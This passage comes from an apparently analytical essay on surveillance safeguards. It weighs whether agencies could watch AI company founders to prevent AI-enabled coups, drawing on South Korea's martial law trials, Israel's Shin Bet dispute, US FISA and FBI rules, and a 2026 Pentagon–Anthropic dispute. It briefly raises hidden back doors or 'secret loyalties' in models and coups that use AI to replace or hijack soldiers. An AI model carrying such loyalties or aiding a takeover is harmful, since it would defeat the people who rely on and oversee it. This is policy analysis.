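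The attempt lasted only hours. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) recounts how lawmakers got past armed soldiers and police around the National Assembly and voted to end martial law. The soldiers used little force, partly because one general had told his men to go unarmed. The court also credited field commanders and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly, and citizens who resisted. The agency that knew the army best did nothing to stop the plot because its commander was part of it.

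The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. By early December 2026 several criminal cases had produced sentences:

| Defendant | Main matter | Sentence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest | 7 years | Final |
| Yoon | Leading the insurrection | Life | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon | Sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years, reduced from 30 | Appeal court ruling |
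| Yeo | Insurrection, including attempts to arrest politicians | 18 years | First court ruling |
| Yeo | The drone flights | 10 years, reduced from 15 | Appeal court ruling |

Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty in the insurrection appeal, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that Yeo's 18-year sentence was the longest given to the five former commanders sentenced that day. The drone case is especially relevant to the guardianship dilemma because a leader who can use security forces to create an emergency does not have to wait for a real one. Prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to provoke North Korea to justify martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

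The government dissolved the command on 31 July 2026 and split its work among three bodies. *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) describes how a new headquarters handles counterintelligence, a support group inspects military security, and investigators elsewhere in the defence ministry deal with espionage and leaks. The ministry also planned to stop routinely gathering information on military personnel, appoint an outside inspector general and report regularly to the National Assembly. These safeguards have not yet been tested under a president who wants to use the new bodies for politics.

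### Refusing an improper order

Ronen Bar, the head of Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, says he refused a prime minister who wanted to use the service politically. Shin Bet works mainly against terrorism and espionage. The cabinet voted unanimously in March 2025 to dismiss Bar, and the Supreme Court froze the decision within hours, according to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court freezes dismissal of Shin Bet chief* (2025).

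Bar gave the court a sworn statement that April. He said that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had asked him more than once to act against citizens protesting against the government. One of them was Gonen Ben Yitzhak, a lawyer and former Shin Bet agent, according to a television report cited in The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu reportedly asked Ronen Bar to act against protest leader*. Bendel's *PM wanted me to obey him, not court* reports that Bar also said Netanyahu had expected him to obey the prime minister rather than the Supreme Court in a constitutional crisis. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Loyalty Over the Rule of Law* lists Bar's other allegations, which include instructions to act without documentation. Nixon's and Johnson's aides had made similar requests of the FBI.

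Netanyahu rejected all this in his own sworn statement. Eichner and Bandel's *Netanyahu in Supreme Court Affidavit* quotes him calling Bar a liar and denying that he had ordered illegal surveillance of protest leaders. Ynet's *Netanyahu accuses Shin Bet chief in court filings of lying* adds that he said he had only wanted to "clarify the limits of the law". His explanation implies that the two men discussed what the service could do about the protests but disagreed about what Netanyahu was asking for. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because part of Bar's statement is secret and he had a reason to present himself favourably while fighting his dismissal.

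Netanyahu also accused Bar of abusing his position by ordering investigations of the prime minister's associates. If true, this would be the opposite danger, a security chief using the agency against an elected leader. Bar announced his resignation on 28 April, and the High Court ruled on the dismissal on 21 May. *Israel's Shin Bet Saga, Continued* (Cohen and Shany 2025) describes how Netanyahu then moved quickly to propose a new head. The court could examine how the government had dismissed Bar, but if Bar refused as he says he did, his refusal protected the protesters only while he held the post.

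During South Korea's martial law crisis, Hong Jang-won, then a deputy director of the civilian National Intelligence Service, told lawmakers within days that Yoon had telephoned him and ordered him to help the military command arrest people. Hong said he had not complied. Yoon disputed the account. Kwak Jong-keun obeyed and sent special forces to the National Assembly, but he gave investigators a written statement early and testified consistently. Choi reports that the court took this into account when it sentenced him to nine years.

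J. Edgar Hoover refused for less principled reasons. In July 1970 Nixon approved Huston's plan to expand illegal surveillance, but withdrew his approval days later, after Hoover objected. Hoover had allowed many of the same methods for years, and seems to have worried mainly about exposure and losing control to other agencies. His objection helped stop the plan, but the plan's intended targets could hardly have relied on him to object the next time.

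Officials find it hardest to refuse an order that looks legal. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) examines the legal confusion that follows when a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order that threatens citizens' liberties. If Congress authorised surveillance of AI company leaders to prevent coups, an FBI director ordered to open a file on a founder who had criticised the president would face a similar problem. The president could give a security reason for the order, and to refuse it the director would have to accuse the president of lying about that reason.

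### Coups and takeovers by elected leaders

Coups have been common worldwide since the Second World War. Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled one of the standard datasets in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. A later count in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 491 coups since 1950, most in dictatorships or very young democracies.

The standard data on coups cannot be used to estimate how likely the head of a company is to stage one. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. This excludes a private company's leaders unless they act through people in the state. It also excludes self-coups, because a president who seizes more power is not removing himself. Yoon's declaration of martial law would not count, even though he used soldiers against parliament.

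Researchers count takeovers by incumbents among the ways democracies end. The political scientist Milan Svolik found in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015) that democracies become much safer from military coups as they age, but that the risk of an incumbent takeover does not fall in the same way. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) reports that open seizures of power have become less common since the Cold War, while more elected leaders have gradually weakened courts, the press and electoral rules, often through laws that their own legislatures passed.

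The share of democratic declines attributed to elected leaders depends on which cases researchers count. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz's *How Democracies Fall Apart* (2016) attributed 40 per cent of democratic failures between 2000 and 2010 to gradual takeovers by elected leaders, about as many as to coups. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg's *A Third Wave of Autocratization Is Here* (2019) put the share of such gradual erosion at about 70 per cent of recent cases, but it included countries where democracy had declined without collapsing. Soldiers still overthrow elected presidents, as they did in Mali in 2020 and Niger in 2023.

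In an old democracy such as the United States, this record makes the incumbent the more likely danger, and a monitoring agency would answer to the incumbent. An agency with files on company leaders could help a president carry out the slow takeover that Bermeo describes, by discouraging the owners of a major communications technology from supporting the opposition. Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that AI companies have staged no coups because companies have never had systems that could replace soldiers. Historical frequencies are a poor guide to that new risk, but a president with the same systems would also be more dangerous than past presidents were.

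### Dictatorships and democracies

Quinlivan and Greitens studied rulers who could choose their security chiefs freely and did not have to fear the courts. An elected leader has to expect that an opponent will one day control the agency, which gives the leader some incentive to accept limits on it. But presidents from both American parties used FBI files against their critics, so the incentive is weak, and it is weakest for a leader who does not intend to leave office.

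Courts made a clear difference in South Korea, where one sentenced a former president to life in prison, and in Israel, where the Supreme Court suspended Bar's dismissal. But the judges acted on events that had become public, and a secret file on a company founder might never reach a judge. In South Korea, soldiers had surrounded parliament on live television, and in Israel, Bar chose to describe private conversations under oath.

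The effect of dividing an agency also depends on the political system. In the dictatorships that Greitens describes, rival agencies competed to please one ruler. South Korea's reformers have split counterintelligence, security inspections and criminal investigations among three bodies, and plan to have outsiders check the work. This could prevent one commander from collecting the files, choosing the suspects and making the arrests, as Yeo planned to do. But if all three answered only to the president, he could still coordinate them, and the split would mainly protect him from their chiefs.

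South Korea's case comes closest to a warning for other democracies, because the command abused its powers after reforms and under presidents chosen in competitive elections. The comparison with the FBI is still imperfect, because the command was a military body with a history of dictatorship and a hostile neighbour to justify its secrecy, while the FBI is a civilian agency with a longer record of judicial supervision.

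## What United States law permits and how well its safeguards hold

Judicial supervision of the FBI's domestic intelligence work dates mostly from the 1970s, when the Supreme Court, Congress and the Justice Department each set limits after COINTELPRO and Nixon-era abuses. An agency that wanted to watch the head of an AI company today would have to comply with those limits or find a way around them.

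### The crime an agency would have to suspect

The most likely charge against company leaders planning a coup is seditious conspiracy. The statute covers two or more people who agree to use force to overthrow the government, oppose its authority or seize its property, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors used it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 to convict Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, and Enrique Tarrio, a former leader of the Proud Boys, relying heavily on messages the defendants had sent to their followers. In January 2025 President Trump commuted Rhodes's sentence and pardoned Tarrio.

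Violent talk alone does not prove seditious conspiracy. In 2012 a federal judge acquitted members of the Hutaree, a Michigan militia, of that charge, although the FBI had recorded their leader talking about killing police officers. She found no evidence that the members had agreed on a plan to fight the federal government.

The statute fits an AI-enabled coup poorly. A founder who plans everything with an AI system has not legally conspired with anyone, because a computer program is not a person. It is also unclear whether taking over the army's robots by hacking would count as force. One person acting alone can commit insurrection or computer fraud, but evidence of either might appear only when the plot was nearly complete. An agency therefore has a reason to rely on powers that do not require evidence of a crime.

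### Inquiries without a factual predicate

The FBI can open an *assessment*, its lowest level of inquiry, without any particular facts suggesting wrongdoing. The guidelines that Attorney General Edward Levi issued in 1976 were much stricter. They required specific facts giving reason to believe that someone was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law before agents could open a full domestic security investigation. Agents could make a shorter preliminary inquiry based on an allegation. Later attorneys general relaxed these rules in 1983 and again in 2002. The 2002 change, made by John Ashcroft after the September 11 attacks, allowed agents looking for terrorists to attend any public event. Michael Mukasey created the assessment in 2008.

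To open an assessment, an FBI agent needs an authorised purpose, such as preventing a federal crime or a threat to national security, and a clearly defined objective. According to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), the agent may then search government records and commercial databases, interview people, follow the subject in public places and recruit informants. The FBI could therefore place an informant in a founder's office before it had any evidence against the founder. It would need to open an investigation before using undercover operations or polygraph tests.

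| Step | What the agency needs | Who approves it | When the target finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose and a clear objective | FBI supervisor | Perhaps never |
| Preliminary investigation | Any allegation or information pointing to a possible crime or security threat | FBI | Perhaps never |
| Full investigation | Facts that reasonably indicate a crime or security threat | FBI | Perhaps never |
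| Criminal wiretap | Probable cause to suspect a listed crime | Federal judge | Normally within 90 days of the end of the tap |
| Foreign intelligence wiretap | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Usually only if prosecutors use the evidence |
| Search for an American's name in foreign intelligence data | Specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence | FBI supervisor or lawyer | Usually only if prosecutors use the evidence |

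An FBI lawyer must review an assessment, and a senior official must approve it, if it concerns a public official, a political candidate, a journalist, or a religious or political organisation or one of its prominent members. The same safeguards apply to certain matters involving universities. Business leaders are not on the list, although the approving official can treat any case as sensitive. A founder who ran a political group would probably qualify, but one who only donated to it might not.

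The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments between 2018 and 2024, and treated roughly 1,200 of them as sensitive. It closed 86 per cent of the most common type without further investigation. Supporters can point out that a preliminary check should rule out cases that need no further investigation, and that the checks were usually short. Of the assessments of this type that went no further, agents closed 63 per cent within 60 days. Supervisors reviewed nearly all recent cases every month, as the rules require. But closing an assessment too readily can mean missing a threat. In 2020 the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported weaknesses in the assessments of several people who later committed terrorist attacks.

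GAO was less satisfied with how the FBI enforces these rules. The bureau relies on employees to report their own violations, which it admits probably produces an undercount, and the Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office only about every four years. The FBI accepted all three of GAO's recommendations. GAO had restricted its findings to official use, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, posted them online.

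### Wiretaps on a domestic suspect

The rules are much stricter if the FBI wants to listen to a founder's calls. Under a 1968 statute, a judge must find probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime on a set list, which includes seditious conspiracy and serious computer fraud. The judge must also find that the tap will probably capture conversations about that crime, and that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, but the judge can renew it. Agents must try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations.

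Nixon's administration argued that it could ignore these requirements when domestic security was at stake. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 1972, in what is usually called the Keith case, after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The defendants were accused of conspiring to destroy government property, and one was also accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The government had overheard that defendant on a wiretap the Attorney General approved without a warrant. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that officials investigating threats to "domestic security" could easily mistake political dissent for danger, so a judge had to decide beforehand whether the surveillance was justified.

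Powell suggested that Congress could write separate and perhaps looser rules for domestic security wiretaps, but Congress has never done so. An agency that suspected a founder with no foreign ties would therefore have to meet the ordinary criminal standard for a wiretap. The six warning signs that a company leader might show would fall far short of it.

The Keith decision left open what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents. Congress addressed this in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court of federal judges to approve wiretaps in these cases. The government applies without the target's lawyer present. It must show that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, but it does not have to show probable cause of a crime. For an American, being an agent generally means knowingly working for a foreign power in spying,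 sabotage or terrorism. The court may not conclude that an American is an agent based solely on political speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

Few Americans become direct targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the government used these individual orders against 606 targets in 2025. Of these, 49 were *US persons*, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and associations. The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 it rejected one from the FBI that did not show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using every place the FBI wanted to monitor.

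### How a foreign investor changes the rules

The government can collect a founder's communications under much looser rules if the founder is in contact with a foreigner it is targeting. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Instead, the FISA court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025.

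If a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund invests in an AI company, as some already have, US intelligence agencies could lawfully target the fund's officials because they work for a foreign government. The agencies would then also collect the founder's emails to those officials, which might discuss data centres, chip exports or the founder's opinion of the president. The National Security Agency (NSA) would normally remove the founder's name from any intelligence report, but officials who received the report could ask for the name if they showed a need to know it. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities in response to such requests in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes the large increase over the previous year to a single report on foreign hackers, so most of the figure may have little to do with politics or business.

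The FBI receives raw messages only for foreign targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation. Those targets made up about 3 per cent of the total in 2025. If the fund's official was one of them, an agent with a specific reason to expect to find foreign intelligence could search the messages for the founder's name without needing evidence that the founder had done anything wrong. To tap the founder directly, the FBI would have to convince the court that the founder was working for the foreign government, and an investment alone would not prove that.

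The law forbids the government from targeting a foreigner as a way of reaching a particular person in the United States. This rule is hard to enforce when officials are interested in both people, as in 1968, when the FBI tapped the South Vietnamese embassy to hear Anna Chennault. Staff with temporary work visas have less protection because they are not US persons. A researcher with such a visa could become a Section 702 target while visiting family abroad if the government expected the researcher to have foreign intelligence.

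The FBI has moved a political case under foreign intelligence rules before. In 1981 it began investigating the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador, an American group opposed to United States policy in Central America, as a possible unregistered foreign agent. It closed that inquiry without finding a violation. In 1983 it opened a second investigation of the group as a suspected supporter of international terrorism, which brought the case under looser, partly secret guidelines. The investigation spread to dozens of field offices and ended in 1985 without charges.

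### Why targets can rarely sue

A person must show a concrete injury to bring a case in federal court, and someone under secret surveillance usually lacks the evidence to do so. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over an army programme that gathered information on civilian protesters. They argued that knowing about the programme discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this effect was not enough to sue without a specific present harm or a threat of a specific future one.

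The Court applied similar reasoning to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government might want to monitor. Some had begun flying overseas to meet their contacts in person. A five-to-four majority held that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the government would intercept their calls, and that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a hypothetical danger. The majority noted that the government must tell criminal defendants when it uses such surveillance against them. But the Justice Department had not been giving this notice to defendants whose cases relied on evidence derived from Section 702. This emerged after the ruling, and the department changed its practice that year.

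Notice of surveillance remains rare because most intelligence is never used in court. ODNI counted only six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it would use certain FISA information. A founder who lost a contract because of something in an intelligence report would probably get no notice, since there would be no prosecution. Even if the founder obtained some evidence, the government might be able to withhold the rest as a state secret.

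Companies have a better chance of challenging surveillance, because they know when the government orders them to hand over data. Yahoo refused an order in 2008 under the law that preceded Section 702. It lost, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance laws. But an order for a founder's private email would go to the email provider, which would have to decide whether to fight it without being able to tell the founder.

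### The Carter Page applications

The best-documented failure of the FISA court's safeguards concerns Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI suspected that Page was working with Russian intelligence. Between October 2016 and June 2017, it obtained a court order to monitor him and had it renewed three times. In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

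Several of these made Page look more suspicious than the evidence justified. The FBI did not tell the court that he had been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the agency about some of his earlier meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Hillary Clinton's campaign and her party had indirectly funded. When agents interviewed Steele's main source in January 2017, he cast doubt on important claims in the reports, but the FBI kept using them in the renewals. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to state that Page was "not a source" for the CIA. He pleaded guilty and received probation. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders lacked probable cause.

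Horowitz found no documentary evidence or testimony that political bias had influenced the decision to investigate, and he thought the decision had an adequate factual basis. In 2023 John Durham, a special counsel appointed under Trump, argued that the FBI should not have opened a full investigation on the evidence it had. Two experienced investigators thus examined the same facts and disagreed about whether there was a sufficient predicate.

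In 2020, Horowitz audited 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of the remaining 25, with an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department judged nearly all of these too minor to affect the court's decision. The audit makes it less likely that the FBI had singled Page out for careless treatment, but it also shows that a judge's approval is weak protection if agents have not checked their facts. An application against an AI founder could depend on claims from a hostile former colleague or research paid for by a competitor, and the founder would not be in court to correct them.

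Congress responded in 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Applicants must now certify that they have given the court any information that might clear the target. They must also disclose and corroborate any political research or press reports they rely on.

### Improper searches for Americans

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data led to many more violations. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the problem to about 2016. Some employees did not understand that they needed a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence from each search. A software tool made this worse by letting them search for thousands of names at once with a single justification. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the way the FBI was applying its procedures violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.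 The FBI changed its systems in 2019, but widespread violations continued into 2021.

Court opinions released in 2023 described some of the people the FBI had searched for. An analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, supposedly because a foreign government was trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign activity to justify a search. Agents also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. In 2022 they improperly searched for a United States senator, a state senator, and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. The targets came from both sides of politics. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, the FBI ran more than 20,000 searches on people linked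 to groups it suspected of involvement in the Capitol attack. Reviewers later found that these searches were unlikely to produce useful evidence.

Searching for a name does not prove that anyone read the person's messages, and many searches returned nothing. According to the court records, most of the violations came from misunderstanding the rules rather than from politicians' orders. But the donor search shows how easily a large search of this kind could include an AI founder who gave money to a candidate.

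The FBI's use of search terms linked to Americans fell sharply after it required lawyers to approve large searches and made staff opt in to searching Section 702 data. ODNI counted 57,094 such terms in the year to November 2023, 5,518 the next year and 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the 2025 total concerned people under investigation, and 786 were mainly intended to protect the person named, for instance from foreign hackers. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent. If that rate applied to all 7,413, about 80 would have broken the rules.

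The Inspector General's office agreed that the widespread misuse appeared to have stopped and that most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The office relied on Justice Department lawyers to decide which searches were improper, and studied only the first year after the 2024 reforms. Some FBI and Justice Department staff worried that agents had become so cautious they might miss a threat.

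Critics argue that the official numbers are too low. An FBI filter let users pick out the people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages without recording this as a search. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) that most uses of the filter would probably have complied with the rules anyway, though he acknowledged that nobody had the data. The Justice Department had the filter shut down, but a secret court opinion in March 2026 reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar one. According to the Brennan Center, the NSA and CIA reportedly were too. The administration planned to appeal. If these reports are correct, nobody outside the agencies knows how many Americans they searched for in 2025.

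### What the reforms prevented

No investigation since the 1970s has uncovered anything comparable to COINTELPRO's fifteen years of organised disruption. Domestic security cases fell substantially after Levi's guidelines, and the Keith decision ended the Attorney General's power to wiretap a purely domestic critic without a judge's approval. The 17 wiretaps that Nixon's White House requested would be much harder to arrange now, because an official would have to swear that a journalist or a presidential speechwriter was committing a crime or working for a foreign power.

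The reforms also made abuses easier to discover. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, but government lawyers and inspectors found the donor search and the errors in the Page applications. The court and the Inspector General's office published many of these findings. Congress created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, which gave members of both parties regular access to secret programmes.

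These protections failed when a president chose to bypass them. After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without FISA orders. The public learned of this from the *New York Times* in December 2005. Bush's lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed the programme when it authorised war against al-Qaeda, and that the Constitution gave the president this power anyway. Congress later brought much of the collection under new law, including Section 702.

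The use of existing files changed less. In 1993 and 1994, Clinton White House staff improperly obtained FBI background files on hundreds of people, many of them officials from earlier Republican administrations. An independent counsel found no evidence that senior officials had committed a crime, and the White House called the requests a bureaucratic mistake. Still, the FBI had sent the files on request, much as it had answered name checks thirty years before.

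### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to agree on an extension, but collection under it continues. The FISA court had approved a new one-year certification in March. Under the transition rules described in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), that approval and the orders to communications companies remain valid until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the final date as 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual FISA order for each target. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill any gap.

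Congress was close to a deal to renew Section 702 before Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Pulte had earlier accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them to prosecutors. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed, though it has since partly recovered. Some supporters want to attach the extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the extension's place in the bill was still unsettled on 18 November.

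The main disagreement is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The government argues that warrants would delay urgent investigations and that agents often search before they have enough evidence for one. It also says Section 702 provides information used in more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure is good evidence that foreign collection is useful, but it does not show how often searches for Americans contribute. Opponents, including the 27 organisations behind the letter in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), want an open debate and object to renewing the law through a must-pass bill. Courts are also divided. A federal appeals court supported the warrant argument in 2019 and a district judge accepted it in 2024, but the FISA court has rejected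 it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

Under a warrant rule, a judge would have to approve a search before the FBI could read a founder's side of conversations with foreign investors, but the NSA could still collect those conversations. The law also matters to AI companies because Congress widened its definition of a communications provider in 2024, reportedly to reach data centres. The Biden administration promised to apply the new definition only to the kind of business that had prompted it, but the Trump administration had made no such promise by the spring of 2026.

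### The watchdogs since 2025

Most of these safeguards depend on officials inside the executive branch who are willing to report problems. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Horowitz was not dismissed, but he left the Justice Department in mid-2025. William Blier, the acting inspector general, announced the Section 702 review that October (DOJ OIG, 2025).

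In January 2025, Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. This left one member and no quorum, so the board could not formally open new investigations or issue reports as a board, though its staff produced a report on Section 702 in 2026. In May 2025, a district judge ruled that Trump had unlawfully removed two of the three members, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court also issued interim orders in 2025 that let Trump keep members of several other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their removal.

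The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, whose creation Attorney General William Barr ordered in 2020, lost its separate status. DOJ OIG reports that the auditing office had long had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would move into another division and that the FBI would abolish the post of its head, who resigned the next month. The FBI also considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some searches for information about Americans, but decided against it for the time being. The 2024 law requires the FBI's deputy director to approve searches involving elected officials, candidates and the media. Dan Bongino, a former talk show host, took that post in March 2025 and declined the Inspector General's request for an interview.

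The administration has a constitutional argument for the removals. The president is responsible for the executive branch, and officials he cannot dismiss may obstruct the policies that voters chose. Presidents of both parties have also complained about inspectors general. But the surveillance rules depend on officials who check the agencies, and a president who can remove those officials can weaken the rules without changing them. The president can also dismiss the FBI director. Congress set a ten-year limit on the job in 1976, partly to separate it from presidential terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

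Some checks remain outside the president's direct control. GAO reports to Congress and completed its audit of FBI assessments in January 2026. The FISA court's judges have life tenure as federal judges. Justice Department lawyers still must review every recorded search for an American, but they answer to the Attorney General and cannot review searches the FBI does not record.

### The domestic terrorism memorandum

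On 25 September 2025, two weeks after an assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7. Trump had himself survived two attempts on his life in 2024. The memorandum directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal agents and local police, to investigate networks behind organised political violence before it happens. It also directs the Treasury to trace the networks' funding and the tax authorities to ensure that tax-exempt groups are not financing the violence.

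The administration presents this as an ordinary response to crime, and investigators sometimes need to follow money to find out who organised an attack. Critics object mainly that the memorandum associates certain beliefs with violence. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", along with extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards traditional views on family and religion. Attorney General Robert Jackson's complaint about the word "subversive" applies here too, because millions of peaceful people hold such beliefs. In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups that might be involved in domestic terrorism.

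A memorandum cannot create a crime or lower the standard for a wiretap. Federal law defines domestic terrorism mainly as dangerous criminal acts intended to intimidate people or influence the government, but does not make it a separate offence. Agents still need a lawful purpose beyond monitoring protected speech. But they can open an assessment without evidence against a particular person, and the memorandum directs them to look at the individual funders of organisations that support violence.

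The FBI could scrutinise an AI founder this way for giving money to a group that organised protests, some of which became violent, even if it did not suspect a coup. It could examine the founder's finances and question people at the company. If the founder sued, a judge would probably ask for proof of a specific injury, and the founder might be able to show only that colleagues were nervous.

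## Pressure that governments already put on AI companies and their leaders

A president can pressure the head of an AI company without opening an FBI inquiry. During 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, made the company withdraw its newest models and demanded testimony from its executives. None of this was part of a programme to detect coups. Officials gave safety or security reasons each time, but critics, and in one case a federal judge, viewed the actions as punishment for the company's opinions.

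### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack with little or no human control. The Defense Department did not at first treat these terms as a security risk, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

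That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency can buy location records. An analyst might need days to work out one stranger's habits from them, but AI could do it for millions of people. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military uses of its tools.

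On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

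Emil Michael, an undersecretary, set out the Pentagon's security reasons in a four-page memorandum dated three days after the announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. This resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalties, since a buyer can't easily rule out that a developer has hidden something in a model. But the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Michael's technical concern would therefore justify inspecting every supplier's models, but it does not explain why he singled out Anthropic.

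The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and the evidence of political motive is strongest here. In his memorandum, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Michael would probably not have been trying to finish a contract with Anthropic if he believed it might sabotage the armed forces.

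Hegseth had used two different laws to label the company, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the opposite results:

| Measure | Effect | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Ended all federal use of Anthropic's products | District court, San Francisco | Blocked, 27 August |
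| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | District court, San Francisco | Blocked, 27 August |
| Risk label under a 2010 law | Kept Anthropic out of sensitive military systems | District court, San Francisco | Struck down, 27 August |
| Risk label under a 2018 law | Keeps Claude out of the military's systems, including those its contractors run | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

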